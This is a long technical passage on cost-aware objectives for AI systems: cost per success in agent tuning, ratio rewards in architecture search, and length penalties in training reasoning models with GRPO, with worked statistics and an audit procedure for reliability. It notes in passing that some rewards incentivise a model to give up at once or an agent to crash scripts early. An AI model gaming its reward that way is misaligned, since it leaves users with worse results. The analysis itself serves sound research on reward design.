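The joystick and XGBoost results contradict each other less than they seem to. Guinet and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ratio did badly mainly when the best configurations were also the most expensive to try. A joystick prototype can be expensive merely because nobody has printed its shell before, which has little to do with how good it is. The ratio is therefore a reasonable choice when a trial's cost is unrelated to the quality of its result, but a risky one when larger and slower models tend to be better.

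Another oddity, which Xie and colleagues point out, is that the ratio leads to the same choices whether every trial costs a hundredth of a cent or a million dollars. An engineer would surely take less risk at the higher price, and choosing trials by the Gittins index has that effect.

The ratio also fails when a trial costs nothing. In *SnAKe*, Folch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied experiments, such as those in chemical reactors, where the cost comes from changing the settings. Repeating the last experiment is then free, so its ratio is infinite. Adding a constant to the denominator avoids this, but they see no obvious way to choose the constant. If every trial has some real overhead, that overhead is the natural choice.

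### Agents tuned by cost per success

When the engineer divides value by running cost instead, they use the ratio to choose which system to deploy. In *Efficient Agents*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned a research agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and multi-step reasoning. They varied one component at a time and calculated the cost per success for each option.

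| Component | Options tested | Their choice | Lowest cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | six models | GPT-4.1 (53.3% correct) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (17.6%) |
| Maximum number of steps | 4, 8, 12 | 8 (52.7%) | 4 (41.8%) |
| Candidate actions per step | 1, 2, 4 | 1 (53.3%) | the same |
| Search sources | two or five | five (59.4%) | the same |
| Memory | six designs | the simplest (56.4%) | the same |

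For each component, they chose the option with the lowest cost per success among those that did not substantially reduce accuracy. This informal accuracy floor determined the two most important choices. Without it, they would have built an agent around Qwen3-30B-A3B, which costs 13 cents per success, compared with about a dollar for GPT-4.1. But Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly answers fewer than one question in five, and none of the hardest ones.

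The accuracy they kept cost little. Each extra correct answer from GPT-4.1 costs $1.40 to $1.90, depending on which of the paper's two prices for the same setup you use. Raising the limit from four steps to eight costs about $3.20 per extra correct answer, which is a fair price for a question that would take a person ten minutes to research. Where the ratio and the floor led to the same choice, that choice was usually easy. The five search sources and the simplest memory both raised accuracy and lowered the cost, so any sensible objective would have selected them.

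The finished agent answers 51.5% of questions correctly at $0.285 each. OWL, the open-source agent that Wang and colleagues compare it with, answers 53.3% at $0.398. The cost per success fell from 75 to 55 cents, or by about 26%. (The abstract gives the new cost as $0.228, which is the figure for the easiest questions only, and calls 28.4% the improvement in cost per success, although that is the reduction in cost per question.)

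The finished agent is also slightly less accurate than the default setup, which scored 53.3%, even though two of the changes had raised accuracy by three and six points on their own. The components may interfere with each other. But the gains may also have been luck, because GAIA's public set has only 165 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about four points, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to favor lucky ones.

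### Five agents under a token budget

Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, a paper from a student workshop, compared five ways to run the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- ReAct makes a single attempt, alternating between reasoning and using tools.
- TCAR adds one call that checks the finished attempt and may rewrite the answer, without new searches.
- Majority voting takes a vote among three attempts.
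- CoT-SC makes three attempts and has the model combine them into one answer.
- Reflexion criticises its own attempt and tries again, up to seven times.

The HotPotQA and FEVER benchmarks require looking things up in Wikipedia, HotPotQA to answer questions that combine several facts and FEVER to judge whether a claim is true. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the accuracy and the tokens used per correct answer.

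| Configuration | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3%, 24,000 | 62.2%, 5,700 | 75.7%, 4,900 |
| TCAR | 39.2%, 31,700 | 63.7%, 9,500 | 85.9%, 5,500 |
| Majority voting | 44.4%, 63,100 | 63.3%, 17,100 | 79.2%, 14,400 |
| CoT-SC | 42.8%, 83,500 | 66.7%, 22,600 | 87.7%, 15,900 |
| Reflexion | 46.0%, 101,300 | 78.4%, 24,000 | 84.7%, 6,700 |

ReAct uses the fewest tokens per correct answer on all three benchmarks, but it is also the least accurate, so a search that maximised correct answers per token would select the least accurate method on each benchmark.

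How bad that choice is depends on the task. On GSM8K, TCAR removes about 40% of the errors for 28% more tokens. Each extra correct answer takes some 10,000 tokens, or one cent at $1 per million tokens, which few buyers would refuse. On HotPotQA, majority voting needs about 300,000 tokens for each extra correct answer, so ReAct is easier to defend there. According to Simhadri, the tasks differ because three attempts at a calculation tend to go wrong in different ways, while three attempts at a search often retrieve the same evidence and repeat the same mistake.

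Reflexion's figures overstate how well it would perform in practice. In these tests it stopped as soon as its answer matched the correct one, which a deployed agent wouldn't know. Simhadri expects it to be less accurate and cost more without access to the correct answers.

Simhadri also plots accuracy against a total token budget, but no agent worked under a limit. Each curve includes an agent's finished questions in order of tokens used, starting with the fewest, so a small budget covers only the questions that turned out to need few tokens. An agent that has to stop partway through its work might do much worse.

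### Searching for a frontier instead

An automatic search can keep score and cost separate instead of combining them into a single number before it starts. This suits retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that the system first looks up. The engineer has to choose the language model, the methods of finding and ranking passages, and many numerical settings. Accuracy, cost, delay and safety all depend on these choices. Bayesian optimisation can look for configurations on the Pareto frontier of these measures, and the engineer can then compare them and pick one. The frontier may differ for another task, so the search should use tasks like those the system will handle.

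*MnasNet* is an older attempt to find several such compromises with one formula. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, searched automatically for neural networks that could recognise images quickly on a phone. They rewarded each candidate network with

accuracy × (latency/T)^w,

where latency is the time per image on the phone and T is a target. With w = −1 and a fixed T, this would rank networks by accuracy per millisecond. They used w = −0.07.

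Doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they chose the exponent so that the slower network would get the same reward as the faster one. This requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, so w ≈ −0.07. The exponent therefore matches the typical elasticity of accuracy with respect to latency in magnitude, but it doesn't measure how much anyone values a faster phone or a correctly labelled photo.

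The reward is therefore almost flat along the frontier. Three networks from Tan and colleagues' search had final scores of 75.2% at 78 milliseconds, 75.6% at 84 and 76.7% at 103. With their target of 75 milliseconds, the formula gives these networks rewards of 0.7499, 0.7500 and 0.7502. This is useful for someone who wants a range of good networks from one search, as they did, but much less useful for someone who needs a particular speed. Setting the target to that speed doesn't help, because T^0.07 multiplies every network's reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

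Later work ran into this problem. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) reports frequent retuning to find the best networks at a given latency, because a small change in the candidates can move the optimum a long way. According to *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024), hitting a latency target this way typically takes seven searches. One of the original searches took four and a half days on 64 specialised processors, so seven would take about a month. In *TabNAS* (2022), which used the same formula to control the size of networks for tabular data, fewer than 1% of searches ended within 5% of the intended size.

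The exponent also depends on the kind of network. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) changed it to −0.15 for small networks, whose accuracy rises faster with latency. *MnasFPN* (2019), which studied object detection, suggests instead that one setting is enough, because the frontiers in its searches had similar shapes.

Stating the constraint explicitly was more dependable. Tan and colleagues already describe a version that ignores latency below the target and sharply penalises latency above it. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* proposes a penalty that grows with the distance from the target in either direction. With that penalty, over half of the searches in *TabNAS* came within 5% of the intended size.

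### When a lucky configuration wins

All these searches estimate the success rate from a limited number of tests, and dividing by a small cost magnifies the error in that estimate. Suppose an engineer tests two configurations on 20 tasks each. The reliable one succeeds 90% of the time and costs $0.02 per task. The unreliable one succeeds 2% of the time and costs $0.001 per task.

The reliable configuration's true ratio is 45 successes per dollar, and the bad one's is 20. But if the bad one succeeds once in 20 tasks, its observed success rate is 5% and its observed ratio is 50, so it ranks above a reliable configuration that succeeds 18 times. The probability that the bad one succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. If the search includes ten such bad configurations, the probability that at least one of them does so is 98%.

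Success rates of 5% and 90% are easy to tell apart. The bad configuration's success rate has a standard error of only about three percentage points, but dividing by its cost of $0.001 gives a standard error of 31 successes per dollar, compared with 3.4 for the reliable configuration. An automatic search can test hundreds of configurations, and the cheapest ones have the noisiest ratios, so the search is quite likely to select a cheap, bad configuration that scored well by chance.

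Testing the bad configuration on 200 tasks instead of 20 makes it much less likely to win by luck. It would need at least ten successes to beat 45 per dollar, and the probability of that is 0.7%. The extra 180 tests cost only 18 cents. An engineer who can't afford more tests for every configuration can at least retest the winner before relying on it. The retest needs new tasks because the old results include any luck that helped it win.

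Another safeguard is to rank configurations by a *lower confidence bound*, a cautious estimate that allows for luck having inflated the observed success rate. The bad configuration, with one lucky success in 20, has a 95% lower bound of 0.26%, or 2.6 successes per dollar. The configuration with 18 successes in 20 has a bound of 72%, or 36 per dollar, so it now ranks well ahead. This method needs no extra tests, but it can still fail. With three lucky successes in 20, the bad configuration would have a bound of 42 per dollar and rank first again.

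The table compares these methods, assuming that the reliable configuration scores exactly 90% in its tests.

| Method | One bad configuration wins | At least one of ten wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio, 20 tasks | 33% | 98% |
| Plain ratio, 200 tasks | 0.7% | 7% |
| Lower bound, 20 tasks | 0.7% | 7% |
| Floor of 80%, 20 tasks | practically 0% | practically 0% |

The floor works best here, and it is the only one of these safeguards that also corrects the objective. A configuration with a true success rate of 5% and a cost of $0.001 per attempt would give 50 successes per dollar, and more testing would not stop it from winning on that ratio.

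Applying a floor still requires enough tests to distinguish configurations just above it from those just below. With 20 tasks, a configuration that succeeds 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing an 80% floor, which takes at least 16 successes. With 200 tasks, its chance of passing falls to about 0.1%.

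## Training language models with rewards that count tokens

Including token count in the training reward changes the model's weights, so a developer can undo it only by training again or going back to an older copy. This makes a mistake harder to reverse than a bad configuration, which an engineer can replace the next day.

Reasoning models learn largely from questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. In a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), each round of training has four steps:

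1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, often 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The method computes each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely.

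Models trained this way often write thousands of tokens even on simple questions, so developers make the reward in step 2 depend on length.

### Five ways to put length into the reward

Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let L be the response length in tokens. Suppose the model can either solve a question for certain in 2,000 tokens or guess at it in 100. The last column shows how often the guess must be right before guessing earns a higher average reward.

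| Form | Reward | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | y/L | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0 | 5% |
| Subtracted penalty | y − λL, with λ = 1/10,000 | 0.99 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 81% |
| Cut-off | y if L is at most 4,000, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |
| Discount per token | γ^L·y, with γ = 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 | 83% |
| Powered penalty | y·(1 + 4/√L) | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0 | 78% |

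A model that guesses and is right 6% of the time gets a higher reward under the ratio than one that always works out the answer. The other percentages depend on the chosen constants and would be lower with a harsher penalty or discount.

Subtracting a penalty of λ per token gives the net-value objective with tokens in place of money, so a correct answer is worth 1/λ tokens. If a million tokens cost $1, setting λ = 1/10,000 makes a correct answer worth one cent. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large λ may make a model collapse into short, wrong answers, while a small λ may barely shorten its answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) instead penalises the difference between an answer's length and a target length stated in the prompt, so answers that are too short also lose reward.

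A cut-off penalises length only when a response reaches the limit. A model trained with a cut-off learns to finish before the limit, whereas a cap added after training only interrupts the model.

For a correct answer, a mild discount is nearly the same as a subtracted penalty, because γ^L is close to 1 − (1 − γ)·L. The two differ on wrong answers, which earn zero under a discount whatever their length. *HMPO* (2026) also gives wrong answers zero at any length, because it multiplies correctness by a length term. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes using several discounts, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible", so that the user can choose.

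It isn't obvious whether a wrong answer should be penalised for its length. If it is, a model that can't solve a question gets the most reward by giving up at once. This saves tokens on hopeless questions, but it also rewards giving up on questions that the model could have learned to solve.

For agents, even L needs a definition. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), which trains coding agents, defines L as the total number of tokens they read and write over all turns.

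### "Intelligence per token" is seldom a ratio

Most of this work trains on objectives from the later rows of the table, although the phrase suggests the first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, aim to maximise "intelligence per token", which they define as accuracy relative to response length, but train with a length cut-off. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) defines token efficiency as performance minus a weighted function of length. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, add a bonus that shrinks as the number of unimportant tokens grows. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the typical reward as accuracy combined with a length penalty.

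The powered penalty comes closest to a ratio for each response. Dropping the 1 from 1 + 4/√L and raising the exponent on L from one half to one would make it a ratio, up to a constant factor. The 1 guarantees every correct answer a reward of at least 1, and brevity adds a bonus.

### Two ratios with opposite results

"Reward per token" can also mean two things when there is more than one question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 100 tokens, and can either solve a hard one in 2,000 tokens or fail it in 100.

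| Objective | Attempt the hard question | Abandon it | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward ÷ total tokens | 2/2,100 = 0.00095 | 1/200 = 0.005 | Abandon |
| Average of each response's ratio | (0.01 + 0.0005)/2 = 0.00525 | (0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.005 | Attempt |
| Subtracted penalty, total | 2 − 2,100λ | 1 − 200λ | Attempt if λ is below 1/1,900 |

The total ratio pools the tokens, so the 2,000 spent on the hard question count against the easy one too. An attempt raises the ratio only if the hard question takes fewer than 300 tokens. In Dinkelbach's method, the penalty per token equals the best attainable ratio, which here is 0.005, or 1/200. That is almost ten times the penalty at which the attempt stops being worthwhile.

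This is still the right objective for someone with a fixed number of tokens and an endless supply of such pairs. With a million tokens, the model gives 5,000 correct answers if it skips the hard questions and about 950 if it attempts them.

The average of the separate ratios favours attempting the hard question, because solving a question can only raise the average. But it gives the hard question very little weight. Cutting the easy answer from 100 tokens to 90 raises that answer's ratio by 0.0011, more than twice the 0.0005 gained by solving the hard question. Training on this objective would therefore mostly push the model to shorten answers that are already short. The objective also fits neither a fixed budget nor a fixed list of questions, so it is unclear which buyer it would serve.

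A developer who writes "reward divided by length" into the second step of GRPO gets the average of the individual ratios, because the program scores each response separately. Dividing total reward by total length requires a different procedure.

### Training on reward per unit of time

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train an agent to maximise total reward divided by total running time rather than by total tokens. The agent writes scripts that process data and train machine-learning models, and some scripts run far longer than others.

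Each script's reward is r − ρδ, where r is its performance score, δ is its running time, and ρ is the same kind of penalty rate as in *Optimal Nudging*. Measuring ρ again before every update would require running many slow scripts, so Tian and Yang estimate it from the stored results of past scripts that look best at the current ρ.

In a simplified setting where decisions don't affect later ones, they prove that exact estimates turn this into Dinkelbach's method. They also bound the loss from inexact estimates, but the bound weakens quickly as running times vary more. If the estimates are off by up to 10% and the slowest action takes eleven times as long as the fastest, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The running times of real scripts can easily vary by more than that, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

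Using the small language model Qwen3.5-4B and the same time budget, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% across 20 of 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. On NanoGPT, where the agent improves the training of a small language model, the margin was 85.7%.

A ratio makes sense when the time budget is fixed, but two problems remain. The ratio adds up the rewards of all the scripts, while a user normally keeps only the best one. And a script that crashes immediately earns about zero, which is more than a slow script earns when its score is smaller than the penalty for its time. Counting every crash as having used the full time limit would remove this incentive to crash. The headline margins are averages, so they don't show how often the trained agent's scripts fail.

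### A tiny penalty at full strength

When a penalty is subtracted from the reward, a very small λ does not always have a very small effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose that every response in a group is correct. Response i then earns 1 − λL_i. The group's mean reward is 1 − λL̄, where L̄ is the mean length, and its standard deviation is λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is therefore

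A_i = (λL̄ − λL_i)/(λσ) = (L̄ − L_i)/σ.

The λ cancels. A group of four responses shows what happens:

| Length | All correct, any λ above 0 | Shortest one wrong, λ = 1/10,000 | Shortest one wrong, λ = 1/10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | +1.34 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 600 tokens | +0.45 | +0.63 | +0.58 |
| 800 tokens | −0.45 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1.34 | +0.53 | +0.58 |

As long as one response is wrong, correctness determines nearly everything. Once all four are right, the update discourages the correct 1,000-token answer almost as strongly as it discouraged the wrong one before. (Implementations such as *HMPO* add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a minute enough penalty does eventually fade.)

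So a developer can't rely on λ to express what a correct answer is worth. At $1 per million tokens, someone who values a correct answer at a dollar should set λ to one millionth. But on every question the model currently answers without error, GRPO would still push towards shorter answers as strongly as if a correct answer were worth a cent.

This is especially bad for reliability. Suppose a shorter way of working fails 1% of the time. About 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no failures, and in those groups only length counts. The other 15% strongly discourage failure, but only after the model has started to fail.

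The same cancellation occurs when every response is wrong. The rewards are then −λL_i, so the shortest wrong response gets the highest advantage. Reward formulas that assign zero to wrong answers avoid this, because all the rewards in such a group are equal and produce no update.

Developers have several remedies. Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 questions, which mixes right and wrong answers. They also discard any group whose responses all earn 0 or all earn 1. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compares lengths only among correct responses and multiplies the length term by the share of the group that is correct. This protects hard questions, but the pressure to be brief is still greatest on questions where every response is correct. Song and Zheng apply that pressure on purpose. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning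 Models* (2025), they reward unused length when all the responses to a question are correct.

### A length preference nobody asked for

GRPO can affect response length even when the reward doesn't depend on it. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its length, A_i/L_i. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.002 if the answer has 500 tokens and −0.0002 if it has 5,000.

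Long wrong answers therefore get the weakest correction per token, while short correct ones get the strongest encouragement. Over many rounds, this pushes correct answers towards becoming shorter and wrong answers towards becoming longer. The 2025 analysis that introduced Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the algorithm, identified this bias. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, any length penalty a developer adds acts on top of the existing bias.

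### DLER: a cut-off at 4,000 tokens

Earlier attempts to shorten reasoning with a length limit had often reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the training algorithm was at fault. They trained two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 7B, on 40,000 competition problems and gave zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the questions received zero reward, mostly because they exceeded the limit.

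Their recipe makes three changes to GRPO. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation raised accuracy on AIME-24 by about three points at a similar length. A looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability preserved words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to begin a new line of thought. Discarding the uniform groups stopped easy questions from dominating. Without that last change, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens even though the model could have used 4,000.

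The table compares the 7B versions with earlier methods. The averages weight the five mathematics benchmarks equally, and the last column follows from them.

| Model | Average accuracy | AIME-24 | Average tokens | Correct answers per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before training | 68.0% | 55.4% | 7,747 | 88 |
| AdaptThink | 66.7% | 53.1% | 5,334 | 125 |
| LC-R1 | 65.3% | 50.2% | 3,671 | 178 |
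| Laser-DE | 67.9% | 55.2% | 3,209 | 212 |
| DLER | 69.7% | 55.6% | 2,405 | 290 |
| DLER, difficulty-aware | 69.5% | 53.9% | 2,167 | 321 |

DLER is more accurate than the original model and its responses are less than a third as long, so it would score higher on any sensible objective. The difficulty-aware version, which has a tighter length limit on questions the model already tends to solve, gives the most correct answers per token. It does slightly worse on AIME-24, the test on which the original model wrote its longest responses, but the difference is half a problem out of 30 and may be due to chance.

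Much of the reduction in length came from wrong responses. On AIME-24, the average wrong response shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and the average correct one from 245 to 108. Shortening an answer that would have been wrong anyway does not lower accuracy.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the cut-off with other length penalties and kept the rest of the recipe, the models moved to different points on the same frontier of accuracy and length. This suggests that the choice of penalty mostly determines which trade-off a developer gets from those the training algorithm makes possible.

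The same approach, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, more than halved the length of responses from a stronger model, Nemotron-8B. The model's average score over the five benchmarks stayed at 73.4%, which hid a drop on AIME-24 from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues recovered this loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, multiplied by 0.7, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME-24 and still used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

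Besides mean accuracy, they measured response times and the share of problems solved at least once in K attempts. DLER-7B solved 83.3% of AIME-24 problems at least once, taking 85 seconds per problem, while the original model took 221. But DLER-7B needed 256 attempts to reach that share and the original only 16, although their single-attempt success rates were almost the same. DLER-7B's successes are therefore probably concentrated on fewer problems. That could make it more consistent on the problems it does solve, as with Claude Opus 5 on Thinkingbox. The main results don't include the share of problems solved in all k attempts, which would show whether it is.

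### Can a token cost be small enough to do no harm?

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can. Suppose that a policy, meaning one way of behaving that training might produce, succeeds with probability p and that its successful responses have an average length of L. Its expected discounted reward is then approximately

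p·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes and the ranking depends only on p, except between policies that succeed equally often. For any finite set of policies, they prove that there is a threshold below 1 above which the best policy always has the highest attainable success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses.

The proof does not establish that any particular γ is safe, because the threshold depends on the closest competing policy. Suppose one policy succeeds 95% of the time and another succeeds 94% of the time with 1,000 fewer tokens. The discount favours the first only if 1 − γ is below about 0.00001. If the gap in success is only 0.1 percentage points, the limit falls to about 0.000001.

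The assumption of a finite set also matters, because if accuracy rises smoothly with length, any positive penalty per token makes the optimum less accurate. On the curve p = 1 − e^(−L/h), subtracting a penalty of λ per token leaves a failure rate of λh at the best length. With h = 500 tokens, that is 5% at λ = 1/10,000 and 0.05% at λ = 1/1,000,000. Ayoub and colleagues reply, in effect, that a deployed model which always picks its most likely next token belongs to a finite set. This is true, but the set is so large that its threshold may lie extremely close to 1.

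Their experiments don't depend on knowing the threshold. They tried several values of γ, kept those at which training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and chose the one with the shortest responses. Requiring a minimum accuracy and then minimising response length may contribute more to the results than the discount does.

Discounting worked well on new questions. On the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B gave responses that were 13–22% shorter, and their accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, with three training runs for each setting. The results for larger models were noisier. Phi-4's responses became about a third shorter, while its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3% on AIME 2025 and fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on a set of olympiad problems. In a separate test on GSM8K, stronger discounts could lower accuracy.

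When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point, partly because the model sometimes shortened the answer itself by leaving zeros off long integers. They therefore discount only the reasoning. They report only single-attempt accuracy and length. Repeated runs would have revealed little about consistency, because the tested models always picked the most likely token.

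### The powered penalty: fewer tokens, more errors

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward meant to shorten answers to easy questions while leaving answers to hard ones alone. A correct answer of L tokens earns 1 + 4/√L, so the rewards for answers of 300 and 600 tokens differ by 0.068, but those for 7,000 and 10,000 tokens differ by only 0.008. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would enlarge both differences to about the same size and push long answers to shorten about as strongly as short ones.

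They trained on 3,200 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and compared the result with two alternatives: a prompt that asks for brevity, and a penalty by Arora and Zanette that standardises lengths within each group. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| Prompt only | 87.7%, 619 | 91.4%, 3,614 | 49.7%, 13,783 |
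| Standardised penalty | 89.2%, 226 | 90.7%, 2,329 | 48.7%, 9,721 |
| Powered penalty | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

The powered penalty is at least as good as the standardised one in every column. It largely spared the hardest test, as intended, and the accuracy it cost came from the easy ones. On GSM8K, correct answers per token rose sevenfold, while the error rate went from 7.4% to 9.9%, a third more errors. (The introduction to the paper gives the drop as 1.4%, but the table of results shows 2.5 points.)

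The training saved about 56,000 tokens for each additional error, worth about six cents at $1 per million tokens. Many users would pay six cents to avoid a wrong answer to a simple sum, which is also the kind of answer they are least likely to check. The smaller 1.5B model became more accurate on all three tests, rising from 76.5% to 86.3% on GSM8K, so a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. The comparison covers only accuracy and token counts.

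### A short reward that works, then degrades

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of a length penalty over the course of training. They trained three Qwen3 models on MATH using GRPO and the reward y − L/6,144, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the response length in tokens, and 6,144 is the maximum length. A correct answer that uses the full length earns zero, the same as giving up immediately.

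At first the reward did what it was meant to do. Responses became shorter and accuracy held up. On questions that a model had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time, accuracy often improved, apparently because long responses had been talking themselves out of a correct line of reasoning. Later in training, the three models diverged:

- Qwen3-1.7B became gradually shorter until about step 35, when its length collapsed. The accuracy of the answers it did give then fell substantially.
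- Qwen3-4B became longer again. Its correct responses kept shrinking, but its wrong ones stayed long, and fewer responses contained a final answer that the program could read.
- Qwen3-8B stayed short and accurate, with a slight increase in length near the end.

He and colleagues suggest that the reward favours short responses without protecting the steps that lead to a solution, so continued training makes the model less able to finish one. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO's averaging within each response may also have contributed, because it weakens the correction of long wrong answers, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

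This study shows why it matters to measure more than mean accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy among readable answers stayed stable throughout, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the decline. Qwen3-1.7B's failures are worse for a user because wrong answers are harder to notice than missing ones. A developer who stopped at step 30 would not have seen either problem.

Their own method, CARE, uses the sampled responses to set the sign of the length term. It splits each group of 16 responses into a shorter and a longer half. Length lowers the reward if the shorter half is more accurate, raises it if the longer half is, and has no effect if they are equally accurate. The last rule also removes the cancellation problem, because the halves are equally accurate when every response is correct.

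These are the averages for Qwen3-4B over four mathematics benchmarks, with up to 16,384 tokens per response:

| Method | Single-attempt success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| DAST | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

ALP penalises length more on questions that the model usually solves. *DAST* (2025) sets a token budget for each question based on its difficulty, and gives a wrong answer that is under budget more reward as its length approaches the budget. In this comparison, training with DAST made the model less accurate and its answers slightly longer.

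Training on correctness alone cut response length by 30%, probably because the 6,144-token limit cut off longer responses. Most of CARE's saving over the original model therefore does not come from its length term. CARE scores 2.6 points higher than plain GRPO and uses 11% fewer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, it scores one point higher and uses 8% fewer tokens. He et al. sampled 32 responses to each test question, enough to count how many questions each model answers correctly every time, but they report only averages in their main comparison.

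## Checking whether reliability has fallen and correcting the objective

Most studies of tuning and training report average success and average cost. An engineer who has used a ratio therefore usually has to measure whether reliability has fallen. A direct test tunes one base system in four ways and compares the results:

1. Choose the base system and the settings that the search may change, such as the token limit and the number of attempts. Set aside a few hundred tasks that no search will use.
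2. Write down the value of a success, the price of an error and the lowest acceptable success rate before seeing any results.
3. Run the same search four times with equal budgets. Maximise the score, then the ratio, then net value, and finally look for the lowest cost above the floor.
4. Run each of the four winners at least eight times on every held-out task, with identical inputs.
5. Record for each run whether it succeeded, whether the system declined to answer, whether a check caught any failure, how confident the system claimed to be, and what the run cost.
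6. Compare all-k success, unnoticed errors, abstention and calibration, which is how well the stated confidence matches the success rate.

The most informative comparison is between the ratio's winner and the net-value winner, because both objectives account for cost. If the two winners succeed equally often on single attempts but the ratio's winner has a lower all-8 success rate, it is less reliable in a way that the single-attempt average doesn't show. Luck in the search can also produce such a gap, so repeating each search with different random seeds helps.

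The experiments below cover only parts of this audit. They vary a token limit, a sampling setting or the number of agents, but none tunes one system under all four objectives, so their evidence about ratio objectives is indirect.

### How many runs are enough

A system with an average success rate of 70% could succeed eight times in a row on as few as 5.8% of tasks, if all tasks are equally hard, or as many as 70%, if it always solves the same ones.

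Distinguishing these cases takes two runs per task, however many tasks there are. If every task has a 70% success rate, two runs on the same task disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the system always solves the same tasks, the two runs never disagree. Ten tasks are almost enough to distinguish the cases, because the first system would have matching results on all ten only 0.4% of the time.

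Real systems usually lie between these extremes, and then two runs are too few:

| Success rates on individual tasks | Average | Two runs disagree | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on half the tasks, 45% on the rest | 70% | 29.5% | 33% |
| 82.5% on four-fifths of the tasks, 20% on the rest | 70% | 29.5% | 17% |

Measuring all-8 success without further assumptions takes at least eight runs per task. If a task has success probability q, its all-8 success is q⁸, but the expected value of any estimate from n runs is a polynomial in q of degree at most n. With fewer than eight runs, an engineer has to assume how success rates are spread across tasks.

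The number of tasks determines how small a change the audit can detect. If all-8 success falls from 66% to 56%, the audit needs about 370 tasks for each version, or nearly 3,000 runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Those runs cost about $30 for System A and $300 for System B. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, because differences in task difficulty then affect both equally.

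Rabanser and colleagues define a measure of consistency as the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task over K runs. This measure overstates consistency when K is small. A system with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 1/K, or 0.2 with five runs. Every version in an audit therefore needs the same number of runs.

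### Different actions with the same verdict

Success rates can miss a change in behaviour even when measured over repeated runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small language models five times on each of 50 tasks that involve entering orders in medical records. They compared the orders themselves as well as the benchmark's pass-or-fail results.

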